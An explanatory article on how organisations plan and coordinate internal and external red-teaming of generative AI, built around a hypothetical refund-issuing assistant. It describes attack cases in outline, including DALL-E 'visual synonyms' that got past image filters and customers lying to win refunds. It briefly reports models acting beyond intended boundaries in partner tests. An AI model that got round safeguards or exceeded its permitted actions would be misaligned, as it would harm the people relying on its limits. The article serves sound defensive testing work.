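# Coordinating internal and external red teams for generative AI: division of work, scope, schedule and handoffs

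## What a red-teaming programme consists of

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its flaws. The red team is the people who carry out the attack, sometimes with the help of software, and the blue team is the people who build and maintain the defences. Organisations that build or deploy generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request) use red teams to learn whether a chatbot will give dangerous instructions, reveal private data or do something else its owner doesn't want. An internal red team works for the organisation whose model or product it attacks. An external red team comes from outside that organisation and may be a contractor, a group of invited experts, a non-profit evaluator, a government institute or members of the public.

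The "red" in "red team" comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025). During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to test the security of classified systems. Commercial cybersecurity later adopted the term and the method. In generative AI, OpenAI has run external red-teaming campaigns since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4, DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and o1 among the later models covered. In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues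 call the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

A campaign is a single red-teaming effort with its own goal, scope, testers and dates. In the sequence Ahmad and colleagues describe, the organisers choose testers suited to the open questions about a model, decide which version those testers will see, give them an interface and instructions, and then turn the results into tests that anyone can repeat with little effort. A programme consists of all the campaigns on a model or product over its life and the rules that connect them.

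A hypothetical product illustrates these terms. A company that trains its own language model is building a customer-service assistant for online shops. Customers type in a complaint, and the assistant looks up the order and can issue a refund without human approval. Users can therefore manipulate it into issuing refunds they aren't owed, as well as into saying things that embarrass its owner.

### Neighbouring kinds of test

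A red teamer testing a refund assistant might pose as a customer whose parcel never arrived, notice which part of the story the assistant rejects, and try again with a better one. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, treats this freedom to adjust as one of the method's main advantages over other tests.

A benchmark, by contrast, puts the same predetermined prompts to every model and usually grades the answers automatically. For the refund assistant, the company could run 500 scripted requests, each with a known right answer, on every new version and count the wrong refunds. It could then compare the counts across versions, but the test would cover only the tricks that its writer thought of. Real benchmarks are much larger. Ofcom describes a proof-of-concept benchmark from the consortium MLCommons, dated April 2024, with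 more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm.

An audit compares what an organisation does with a stated standard. The refund assistant's auditor would read the company's refund policy, logs and list of past flaws, and check that the company repaired the flaws it claims to have repaired. She might do this without using the assistant at all. Audits of this sort are still immature in AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, no standardised external audits yet exist to check whether leading developers follow their own published safety frameworks.

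A penetration test targets the computer systems. Its testers would try the login pages, the order database and the connection to the payment system, and they succeed when they gain access that nobody granted them. They could find the payment system unprotected even if the assistant refuses every fraudulent request, and a red teamer could talk the assistant into a refund without breaching any computer, so a product that passes one kind of test may still fail the other.

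In practice people use these words loosely. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automated attack methods, which fire off prompts in bulk and score the answers, blur the line between red teaming and benchmarking. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported after a workshop on AI testing that people often use "red teaming" interchangeably with capability elicitation, the work of finding out what a model can do at all. OpenAI draws the line more tightly. In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), biologists who scored how far a model would help a novice were doing "expert probing", and red teaming means stress-testing particular safeguards. (Safeguards are the measures that prevent or limit harm, whether in the model itself, such as trained refusals, or around it, such as filters, monitoring and account bans.)

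Sources also disagree about who repairs the flaws. Ofcom has the red team fix what it finds, whereas CSET holds that red teaming only measures security and doesn't by itself improve it. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, gives an older and clearer division of labour, in which the red team imitates the adversary, the blue team defends, and a neutral white team referees and monitors compliance with the rules. Under this division the blue team makes the repairs, so the red team has to hand over every finding. A finding here means a documented flaw, with the evidence someone else needs to reproduce it and a judgment of how serious it is.

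Majumdar and colleagues think that attacking a finished model misses most of the purpose of red teaming, and that a red team should question a project from its first day, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all. For the refund assistant, the team would ask whether software should be able to pay out money unsupervised. They have a point, because testing the model with prompts can't answer that question. But most documented red teaming consists of attacks on existing models, and those attacks are where internal and external teams mostly have to work together.

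Even a well-run campaign can prove that a weakness exists but never that none does, as CSET points out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a campaign's findings can depend on the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools.

### The stages of a model's life

Testers usually attack an earlier version of the system than the one customers will use, and successive versions can differ greatly.

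| Stage | What is new | What this does to earlier results on the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Training on a vast body of text yields a model that continues text | No earlier results exist. Testers see raw knowledge, but the model follows instructions poorly |
| Trained for refusals | Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones | Requests that worked before now fail. Others start to work, because the model has become more useful |
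| Wrapped in filters and tools | The company adds filters, the order database and the refund function | A lie that once produced a wrong sentence now produces a payment. A filter may stop an attack that fooled the bare model |
| Released | Real customers arrive, and the company can monitor them and ban accounts | Attackers have more time than any tester had, but the company can now catch them in the act |
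| Updated | The company changes the model, the filters or the refund rules | An old flaw may come back, and an old finding may describe something that no longer exists |

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of model access, from a bare early version to the live product. They warn that findings from early testing may be unusable because a later version has made them obsolete. But they don't dismiss early testing, which shows developers the underlying risk before safeguards hide it and leaves time to change the training. New features also bring new flaws. When OpenAI gave GPT-4o the ability to hold spoken conversations, red teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when answering, which no test of a text-only model could have caught.

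Tools widen the gap between stages. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the effect of the "harness", the software that gives a model tools, memory and the chance to retry. A model may finish a long task with a harness that tracks progress and repeats failed actions, but never finish it with a simpler one. The number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) also matters. In one set of cyberattack exercises that the UK's AI Security Institute ran, raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top of the range. A contractor who tests the refund assistant for an afternoon in a bare chat window is therefore testing a weaker system than the one a patient fraudster will attack.

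Dividing the work into separate stages is a simplification. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the standard stages for compatibility with existing standards, but warns that AI agents, systems that plan and act over many steps with little supervision, blur the boundaries between them, and that agents' behaviour in use is hard to predict from tests before release. The refund assistant is a modest agent of this kind. Its testers can at least record which snapshot they attacked, meaning one fixed, identifiable version of a model or system with a known set of safeguards switched on or off. A finding recorded without its snapshot is almost useless a month later.

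### Who the outside testers are

Much of the testing still happens inside the companies that develop the models, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* observed in November 2026. Outside testers work under quite different terms, which affect what they can find.

Red-teaming firms work under contract on systems that other companies built. Two of the people interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming practice, worked for such firms and saw the job as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks. Other interviewees, including a risk-management specialist, saw it as catching harmful content before release. A client who wants to catch harmful content but hires people who simulate adversaries will get a competent report on technical risks instead.

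Invited experts bring knowledge that a developer lacks, such as knowledge of medicine or a region's politics. OpenAI recruited them through an open call in 2023, with experience of language models optional. It offered to pay them for each project, usually required a non-disclosure agreement, and said that a member might contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. A medical expert can recognise bad medical advice immediately, but won't learn the product well in so few hours.

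Non-profit evaluators use their own methods. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It received the final version, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails), and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public account. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. An "independent" evaluator in this setting chooses its methods and reaches its own judgment, but it may not be free to publish what it wants.

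Since November 2026 some of these organisations have also had embedded evaluators at OpenAI, meaning people who work within the developer's premises and systems for a period. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names the first four organisations as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and reports that assessors may see unreleased models, source code and training data where their evaluation requires it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Both accounts may well be right, since an evaluator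 can have extensive access to code but very little access to the engineers who could explain it.

Government institutes test by arrangement with the developer. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on safety, that it had worked with the American and British institutes. It also said that outside assessors of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final launch candidates.

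Bounty programmes and public events are the most open forms of red teaming. In a bounty programme, a company publishes rules and a prize, and anyone who meets the rules may claim the prize without an invitation. Ahmad and colleagues cite Twitter's algorithmic bias bounty of 2021 as an early case. A public event, such as the one at DEF CON, brings many people together for a short time to test the same models. CSET argues for such events on the grounds that they reach ordinary users, who otherwise have few ways to report how a model behaves. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that the idea has wide support but that few organisers have tried it at scale.

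### What needs coordinating

The company behind the refund assistant has an internal red team of six and has hired a contractor's team of four. Release is 60 working days away. Ten testers over 60 days provide at most 600 person-days, and the actual total will be lower because the contractor can't begin without a signed agreement, working accounts and a snapshot to attack. Nobody has appointed a white team, so someone at the company will have to settle four matters.

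- Division of work, or who tests what. If nobody decides, both teams will probably start with the missing parcel, the most obvious fraud, and neither will try the assistant in Portuguese.
- Scope, meaning the versions, components, kinds of harm and methods that a campaign covers or leaves out. The contractor needs to know whether it may attack the payment system or only talk to the assistant.
- Time. The blue team will go on changing the assistant throughout the 60 days. A contractor who finishes before the filters go in has tested a different product, and one who starts on day 55 leaves no time for repairs.
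- Handoffs, the transfers of a model, a test environment, a finding or a responsibility from one team to another. A careless one can harm strangers: OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in tests at two outside partners, weaknesses in set-up and controls had let its models act beyond the intended boundaries.

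## Dividing the work between internal and external teams

The company behind the refund assistant must divide the targets between its own six testers and the contractor's four according to what each team can do that the other can't.

### What each side brings

Employees can start earlier than outside testers because they can attack versions of the assistant that nobody outside the company may see yet. They also know which requests the filters catch and how the refund function checks an order, and the company can show them trade secrets that it would keep from a contractor. Ahmad and colleagues write that at OpenAI, internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test, because they see the early results first and know how the developers built the model. Outside experts then refine those areas or add new ones.

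The same paper gives four purposes for bringing outsiders in:

- To discover new risks, especially when a model gains an ability or a medium that nobody has tested before.
- To stress-test safeguards. Red teamers working on DALL-E found "visual synonyms", harmless-sounding descriptions of things that look like forbidden ones, which got past the defences against sexual images. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.
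- To supply expertise. Scientists helped to judge how well the o1 models could write protocols for biology experiments, and how they performed on laboratory safety.
- To assess risks independently, which reduces conflicts of interest or the appearance of them.

Independence is the only purpose that strictly requires outsiders, because no employee is independent of her employer. A company can hire its own biologist or have its own staff attack its filters. For these other purposes, companies use outsiders mostly to save money. Few makers of shop software, for example, would employ a specialist in Brazilian consumer fraud all year for one release.

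OpenAI considers timing, subject expertise and the sensitivity of its intellectual property when it chooses between internal and external teams. For the refund assistant, employees are the better choice at first on timing, because the contractor has no signed agreement yet. The contractor has the more relevant expertise if two of its testers grew up speaking Portuguese and nobody on the staff did. Employees are also the better choice for testing the secret formula that scores how likely a customer is to be lying, because it is sensitive intellectual property. These criteria can conflict. The formula may handle Portuguese complaints badly, but the testers with the right expertise aren't allowed to see it. Ahmad and colleagues don't rank the criteria for such cases. The company could let the contractor attack the assistant in Portuguese without showing it the formula, then have an employee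 compare the results with the formula's scores.

Outside campaigns also take money and staff time that small organisations may not have. Ahmad and colleagues note that red teamers often have research or business interests, so early access to a model can give them an unfair advantage.

Microsoft recently committed money to outside expertise. It announced an External Red Team Alliance in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, published in the last week of July 2026 according to a notice from NYU (2026). One part of the alliance consists of gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, including $25,000 to the NYU Alignment Research Group. The other part is a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's own red teaming when it requires knowledge of a particular language, culture or technical field.

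The gifts are unrestricted, so the labs choose their own questions and owe Microsoft no deliverables. That protects their independence, but it doesn't commit anyone to test a particular product before release. The specialist network could do that, though Microsoft says it is still building the network. Microsoft's stated reason for the alliance is that no single internal team can match the range of languages, regions and technical fields in which models fail. A company could accept this claim about breadth and still think its employees search well within their own fields.

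### Whether insiders have blind spots

A more ambitious argument for outsiders is that employees search badly even in areas they know. On this view, insiders search where they know the company built defences, so they miss flaws elsewhere that someone without that knowledge would find.

Internal red teamers usually know the defences, but this becomes less true as a company grows. In a large firm, a red teamer may never have spoken to the engineer who wrote the refund filter.

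Insiders who know a system's defences don't necessarily search only around them. Someone who knows that the filter handles English well and Portuguese badly will go straight to Portuguese. Still, there is some evidence that insiders have habits. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* said that insiders follow familiar paths, and social media companies offer a longer record. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that platforms that first relied on their own engineers and employees to judge harmful content often underestimated the harm to women, to marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and to people with stigmatised sexual and gender identities.

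But this record suggests that the employees missed those harms mainly because few of them had suffered them, not because they knew the defences. A contractor staffed by similar engineers would probably miss the same things, whereas a company with a more varied staff might not. Gillespie and colleagues also suspect that employees have conflicting incentives. A tester whose colleagues want to release soon has a reason not to look too hard for problems, however well she understands the product. An outsider can help, provided that her next contract doesn't depend on pleasing the people who want the release.

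The recorded cases are only partial evidence on whether insiders miss flaws that outsiders find. The voice imitation that red teamers found in GPT-4o fits the argument well, because nobody had set out to test for it. The visual synonyms in DALL-E fit badly, because the outsiders broke a defence that OpenAI had already built. Ahmad and colleagues don't compare the outsiders in either case with an internal team that had the same version and the same hours, so the employees might have found both flaws in another week.

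Sceptics object that outsiders waste time learning the system and then report flaws the company already knows about. If the contractor's four testers have 20 days each, the company is paying for 80 person-days, and a week spent learning how orders, refunds and filters work uses 20 of them. If the contractor then reports 30 flaws and the company already knew of 12, each of the 18 new ones took about four and a half person-days. Hiring the contractor was the better choice only if the company's own six testers would have found fewer than 18 new flaws with 80 more person-days. They probably would have found fewer if they had run out of ideas, but a manager can't know this in advance.

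The 12 repeats also have some value. If two teams find the same flaw independently, a fraudster will probably find it too, so the company should fix it early.

A briefing can shorten the contractor's learning period but can also pass on the staff's assumptions. The company would do best to explain on the first day how refunds work, but hold back its list of known flaws until the contractor has finished its own search. An evaluator embedded with the staff will need less briefing but may pick up more of their assumptions.

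The argument therefore supports paying for testers with a different background and different interests, which is a more modest conclusion than the usual one. Not knowing the defences is worth much less, and testers learn them in about a week.

### The testers and the public

Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research focus more on how companies treat outside red teamers than on what those red teamers find. They compare red teaming with content moderation, in which social media companies gave disturbing work to contract workers and long overlooked the harm it did. Employees who red team usually have secure jobs, though they may not be free to refuse an assignment. Outsiders' circumstances vary far more. Anthropic's researchers recruited several hundred untrained crowdworkers to make a chatbot misbehave, and over 2,000 volunteers attacked models at DEF CON in 2023. Some invited experts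 receive prestige, free use of a model or the prospect of a job instead of money. Companies increasingly shift the work to data vendors, often overseas, where workers have fewer protections.

The work can also cause psychological harm. A red teamer may have to pose as a harasser or a trafficker, invent a plan that person would follow, and then read the answer to judge how useful it is. Content moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder from seeing similar material. Red teamers also have to imagine it, and Gillespie and colleagues warn of "moral injury", the distress that comes from acting against one's own moral code. Organisers can offer content warnings, breaks, the right to opt out and access to therapists, but volunteers and crowdworkers get only what the organisers choose to provide. An event may have harmed participants even if nobody used the therapist on call.

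The essay contains no new data and acknowledges that hardly anyone has studied red teamers' mental health. Still, the two jobs expose people to much the same material, so the comparison is a reasonable basis for precautions. Ahmad and colleagues, writing from the developer's side, also call for fair pay, informed consent and mental health support.

If a company's employees keep the interesting attacks on the payment function and a vendor gets all the threats, slurs and talk of suicide, the harm from handling that material falls on the vendor's staff, who probably have less support. The company should agree on pay and opt-outs with the vendor before assigning such material, and its own staff should handle some of it.

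Involving members of the public in red-teaming raises a different difficulty. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They conclude that these events let the public evaluate systems that companies have already built, but not help shape those still in development. They ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used". Gillespie and colleagues add that volunteers depend on the companies to give them access and to act on what they find, and that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative.

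Singh and colleagues would keep public events, which they value for teaching people how these models fail. But the events come too late for some questions. If the refund company invites 50 shoppers to attack the assistant in the last week before release, they may well discover that it distrusts people who write in dialect. The company decided a year earlier to have software judge a customer's honesty, so it would have had to invite the shoppers then for them to have much influence on that decision.

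### Three ways to divide the ground

The simplest arrangement is for the internal team to test before the external team. Ahmad and colleagues see a use for internal testers early on, when their observations can guide an outside campaign. The employees clear away the easily found flaws, so the contractor can spend its expensive days on a product that no longer fails the simplest attacks. But the contractor's brief then tends to repeat the employees' omissions. If they never thought to test in Portuguese, the brief will probably omit it too. Any delay in the internal work also reduces the contractor's time.

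Both teams can instead test the same things in parallel. The company then pays twice for the work they duplicate, but it can compare the teams directly, and neither team can influence the other as long as they don't share notes. Parallel work makes most sense where a missed flaw would be very expensive. For the refund assistant, both teams would test the function that pays out money, but probably not the politeness of its replies.

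Giving each team a separate area provides the widest coverage for the money. The employees might test the payment function and the secret scoring formula, while the contractor tests messages in Portuguese, Spanish and dialect. This arrangement follows OpenAI's criteria of expertise and intellectual property most closely. But neither team checks the other's work. If the employees miss half the flaws in the payment function, no second team will find them, and the company won't know they exist.

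European financial law divides testing between internal and external teams over time. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected financial firms to carry out a threat-led penetration test, which imitates real attackers on the firm's live systems, at least every three years. Firms may use their own testers but must contract external ones "every three tests" (Article 26(8), EUR-Lex). FMA's *DORA*, a guidance page from the Austrian financial supervisor, explains this as every third test. Banks that the EU classes as significant may use only external testers, and the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) names the European Central Bank as the authority responsible for their tests. According to a recital to the law, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, internal testers are allowed so that firms can use resources they already have.

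The authority must approve internal testing and check that the firm has dedicated enough resources and avoided conflicts of interest. An outside provider must always supply the threat intelligence, meaning information about who might attack and how. So even when employees carry out the attack, an outsider has a large say in which attackers they imitate. An AI company could copy this cheaply by paying an outsider for a few days to write the threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, to whom, by what means and with what resources. Its own staff would then carry out the attacks. This would partly counter the staff's tendency to follow familiar paths, even where secrecy keeps outsiders away from the product.

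DORA's timetable would be harder to copy. At the minimum pace, a firm that otherwise relies on its own testers would use external testers only once every nine years. Developers replace language models much sooner, so an AI company that adopted the rule would have to count major releases instead of years. DORA also covers attacks on computer systems rather than on a chatbot's judgment.

### Estimating what both teams missed

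When two teams test the same things, the number of flaws both teams found gives a rough idea of how many they both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch, mark and release some deer, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. If many are, the herd is probably small.

Suppose that the employees find 40 flaws in the refund assistant, the contractor finds 30, and 12 are the same. The company then knows of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 distinct flaws. Of the contractor's 30, the employees had already found 12, or 40%. If the contractor's 30 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the employees must have found about 40% of the total, and 40 is 40% of 100. With n1 and n2 for the two teams' counts, m for the matches and N for the estimated total, the calculation is:

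N = n1 × n2 / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

About 42 flaws would then remain undiscovered. This figure is rough, because the estimated total would fall to 86 with 14 matches instead of 12 and rise to 120 with 10. It also counts every flaw equally, although one that allows unlimited refunds matters more than 20 rude replies.

The formula works only if the teams search independently, all flaws are equally easy to find, both teams attack the same unchanged snapshot, and everyone agrees on which findings are duplicates. The table shows how the estimate changes when one of these conditions fails. The true number of flaws is 100 unless the table gives another figure.

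| What goes wrong | Figures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor reads the employees' list and retries the same tricks | 20 matches: 40 × 30 / 20 = 60 | Too low |
| The contractor reads the list and avoids everything on it | 3 matches: 40 × 30 / 3 = 400 | Too high |
| Some flaws are easy and others hard. Of 150 flaws, each team finds 40 of the 50 easy ones and 10 of the 100 hard ones | About 33 matches: 50 × 50 / 33 ≈ 76 | Too low, by half |
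| The blue team repairs 20 of the employees' 40 flaws before the contractor starts | The contractor finds 24, with 6 matches: 40 × 24 / 6 = 160 | Too high |
| The triage staff count two findings as the same only if the wording is almost identical | 8 matches: 40 × 30 / 8 = 150 | Too high |
| They count any two refund tricks as the same | 16 matches: 40 × 30 / 16 = 75 | Too low |

Repairs distort the estimate so badly because they remove only flaws that the employees had found. Similarly, if hunters shot only marked deer, biologists would find few marks in the second batch and greatly overestimate the size of the herd.

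Software engineers have used the method for decades, mostly on inspections, in which several people look for defects in the same document. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested it on requirements documents with known defects that software professionals at NASA had inspected. For every possible group of two or more inspectors, they compared the estimated number of defects with the real number. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, they could be substantially too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough. With four or five, versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%.

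Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also say that estimates of the remaining faults come out too low, because software work doesn't fully meet the method's assumptions. They propose a correction based on experience. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) prefer a range to a single figure in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*. A review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, concludes that most of the research evaluated the method and that experience of applying it was still lacking.

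A language model can give a different answer each time to the same prompt, so a flaw may appear in only one attempt out of 20. Both teams will tend to miss such flaws, which again pushes the estimate down. But internal and external teams also differ from a group of similar inspectors, because a company hires outsiders in the hope that they'll find what its staff can't. If they do, the flaws that are easy for one team are hard for the other, the lists share fewer flaws than chance would produce, and the estimate comes out too high. A manager who gets an estimate of 100 flaws should know whether the external team tends to find the same flaws as her staff or different ones before she decides whether the real number is likely to be higher or lower.

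Two teams also count as only two inspectors, fewer than the four that Briand and colleagues recommend. The company could count more inspectors by recording which of its ten testers found each flaw. That helps only if the testers write down their findings before they talk to their colleagues, because people who work in the same office soon pick up each other's ideas.

The method fails when the teams test different areas. If the employees test only the payment function and the contractor tests only conversation in Portuguese, they might report 40 and 30 flaws, with 2 matching by chance. The formula then gives 600, which is almost useless as an estimate for the assistant because the low overlap comes from the assignment. With no matches, the formula divides by zero and gives no answer. A lack of duplicates also doesn't show that the teams were thorough, because the two lists would be the same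 if each team had missed nine flaws in ten.

A company that wants both wide coverage and an estimate of the total number of flaws can divide most areas between the teams and assign one to both. For example, both teams might spend two days testing missing-parcel fraud in English, on the same snapshot and without comparing notes. If the employees find 10 flaws, the contractor finds 9, and 6 match, the estimated total is 15, of which the company knows 13. This estimate rests on small numbers and covers only the shared area, but if it were far higher than the number of flaws found, the company would have good reason to distrust both teams' lists for the other areas.

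Where only one team tests an area, planted flaws can help estimate how many real flaws it contains. Briand and colleagues trace this idea to a 1972 proposal. For example, the company could restore ten old flaws in the contractor's copy of the assistant without telling the contractor's testers. If the testers find five of the ten, they have presumably found about half of the real flaws in their area too, so 25 real findings would suggest a total of about 50. Critics of the technique objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. If so, the testers have found less than half of the real flaws, and the true total is above 50. Using the assistant's own old flaws makes the test more realistic but doesn't remove the objection, because somebody has already managed to find each of them.

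## Setting scope and rules of engagement

Suppose the refund company has assigned the conversations in Portuguese to the contractor. The contractor's testers still don't know whether they may forge a receipt, or what to do if a real customer's address appears on the screen. Before testing starts, the company has to answer such questions in a written threat model, scope and rules of engagement.

The threat model describes the attacker. For the refund assistant, the attacker is a customer with an ordinary account and a few evenings to spend who wants refunds she isn't owed. The scope defines what the testers examine, here the refund tool and the chat in English and Portuguese. The rules of engagement are the written agreement on what testers may do, when they must stop, whom they tell and what protects them. For example, the testers may not use real customer accounts and must stop if they gain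 access to one.

A company can get one of these right and another wrong. If most refund fraud comes from call-centre staff who edit orders, testers who imitate customers will miss it, even if they know the chat well. A campaign that imitates the right attacker and has the right scope can still harm a stranger if nobody has told the testers when to stop.

### From early results to a signed list

According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI employees make an initial ranking of the areas to test, based on where a new model is likely to be more capable, which content has caused trouble before and how people will use the product. OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, but was more concerned with misinformation and bias for DALL-E 3. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a software security community, recommends starting with applications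 that handle sensitive data or trigger business actions, and the refund assistant does both.

Suppose the employees try 50 scripted frauds in each language on an early version, and the assistant pays out on 4 in English and 11 in Portuguese. They would put Portuguese fraud at the top. They then turn each area into a question that names the harm, the person harmed and the source of the harm, as Ahmad and colleagues recommend:

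- Can a dishonest customer get money out of the company by lying in Portuguese?
- Can one customer get the assistant to reveal another customer's address?
- Does the assistant turn down honest customers more often if they write in dialect?

The dialect question involves no attacker, because the harm comes from the assistant itself. A threat model borrowed from computer security could easily leave it out.

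The questions also have to be specific enough to answer. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) offers a rubric for checking whether a red-teaming objective is concrete, measurable and realistic, and whether the organisers could broaden it. "Is the assistant safe?" is neither concrete nor measurable. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) also recommends that organisers decide beforehand how much risk they can accept. The refund company might accept one wrong payment in 100 attempts if the sum is £5, but not if it is £500.

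The company must also decide how many times testers should repeat an attack, because the model's answers vary. OWASP gives the example of a prompt that works only after 15 attempts, which testers should still flag. But even 15 attempts will often miss a rare flaw. An attack that works one time in 20 has about a 46% chance of failing 15 times in a row (0.95^15).

The contractor's Portuguese speakers should write their own list before they see the company's, and the contractor then amends the company's list. They might point out that many Brazilian shoppers pay in instalments, so a customer could pay one instalment and claim back the full price. Finally, both sides agree on the practical terms and sign. For security tests of AI companies, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that the terms could cover the testers' expertise, the size of the team, the length of the campaign and the testers'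 initial access to internal code.

### The contractor's page

The signed scope for the refund assistant could fit on one page.

| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A customer with an ordinary account and no inside help, who wants refunds she isn't owed |
| Team and time | Four testers, 20 working days each, starting when the snapshot and the accounts work |
| Version | Snapshot 14, with trained refusals and all filters on. The company gives any changed version a new number |
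| Components | The chat in English and Portuguese, and the refund tool, which testers may reach only through the chat |
| Harms | Unearned refunds, exposure of other customers' data, worse treatment of honest customers because of how they write, abusive replies |
| Open time | 16 of the 80 person-days go to any other harm the testers can think of, within the same components |
| Methods | Typed conversation, invented stories, forged receipts, and up to 1,000 automated messages a day. Testers use only the 20 invented customer accounts |
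| Exclusions | Login pages and payment system (a penetration tester covers them). Scoring formula (a trade secret, which employees test). Spanish (nobody tests it, and the company won't offer it at launch) |
| Stop conditions | A tester who reaches a real account, a real payment or an excluded system stops at once, looks no further and phones the company |
| Contacts | The company's campaign lead by day and its duty engineer by night. If neither answers within 30 minutes, all testing pauses |
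| Evidence | Testers save the whole conversation, the snapshot number and the results of ten repeats. They black out personal data, store everything in one encrypted folder and delete their copies 30 days after the retest |
| Flaws outside the scope | Testers report them the same day. The company won't take legal action over an accidental discovery reported in good faith |
| Disturbing material | Only testers who have agreed in writing handle it, for at most two hours a day. They may stop without giving a reason or losing pay. The company pays for counselling during the campaign and for three months afterwards |
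| Changes | Both leads sign each change, with the date, the reason and the name of the person who asked for it |

Most of these items match entries in OWASP's checklist for rules of engagement, which includes approved techniques, data handling, escalation and emergency procedures. Each exclusion also comes with a reason and the name of whoever tests that part instead. Otherwise, the contractor and the employees may each assume that the other is testing Spanish.

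The two-hour limit is a guess. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends that organisers of campaigns on psychological harms limit testers' exposure to such content and provide recovery services, but it doesn't propose a number of hours. Automated attacks may reduce the time people spend on unpleasant content, as Ahmad and colleagues hope, but somebody still has to check the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) left both the attacking and the scoring to AI models, but they still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed a sample of the output. The refund company should therefore extend the same limits to its own employees who read the contractor's findings.

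A tester's right to stop can leave gaps in the testing. If the only Portuguese speaker who agreed to handle threats of suicide changes her mind in the second week, nobody will test how the assistant responds to them in Portuguese. The company should record the gap and either find someone else or leave it untested, rather than press her to continue.

### What AI red teams can take from cybersecurity

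Written agreements of this kind have long been normal in cybersecurity, but AI red teaming began without them, or at least without a standard format. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues reviewed six exercises, five by AI companies and one at DEF CON, and found no common approach to scope, structure or success criteria. The US government had asked NIST for guidelines in an October 2023 executive order. At a February 2024 workshop to help NIST write them, Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon proposed a list of things to settle before any test, including the system under test, the threat model, the vulnerability sought and the measure of success. The proposal appears in the university's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024).

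Sinha and colleagues think AI red teams should adopt the methods of cybersecurity instead of inventing their own. They compare 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cybersecurity red teaming, using counts from an earlier review. None of the AI papers reports a pre-engagement stage, in which the two sides agree on goals and rules before anyone attacks, and none reports scanning the system or analysing its vulnerabilities first. The cybersecurity papers cover the stages of a campaign better, but none of them reports an attack on an AI component.

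These counts probably exaggerate the difference in practice. Many papers on AI attacks describe research, and a researcher who attacks a freely available model on her own computer has no client to sign an agreement with. Feffer and colleagues' 2026 review of 228 exercises and methods also found that instructions for human testers often include rules about what not to do. Still, a reader couldn't learn how to draw up an agreement from the 99 papers alone.

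Sinha and colleagues set out what each side owes the other:

| Matter | The host organisation | The red team |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and rules | Defines the scope, the attackers of most concern and the reports or demonstrations it wants | Contributes its experience to the rules, then follows them and puts the host's goals first |
| Legal protection | Protects testers who act in good faith, through bounty programmes and exemptions for research | Acts in good faith and stays within the agreed limits |
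| Disclosure | Sets a disclosure policy and allows publication after a grace period | Reports flaws in line with that policy |
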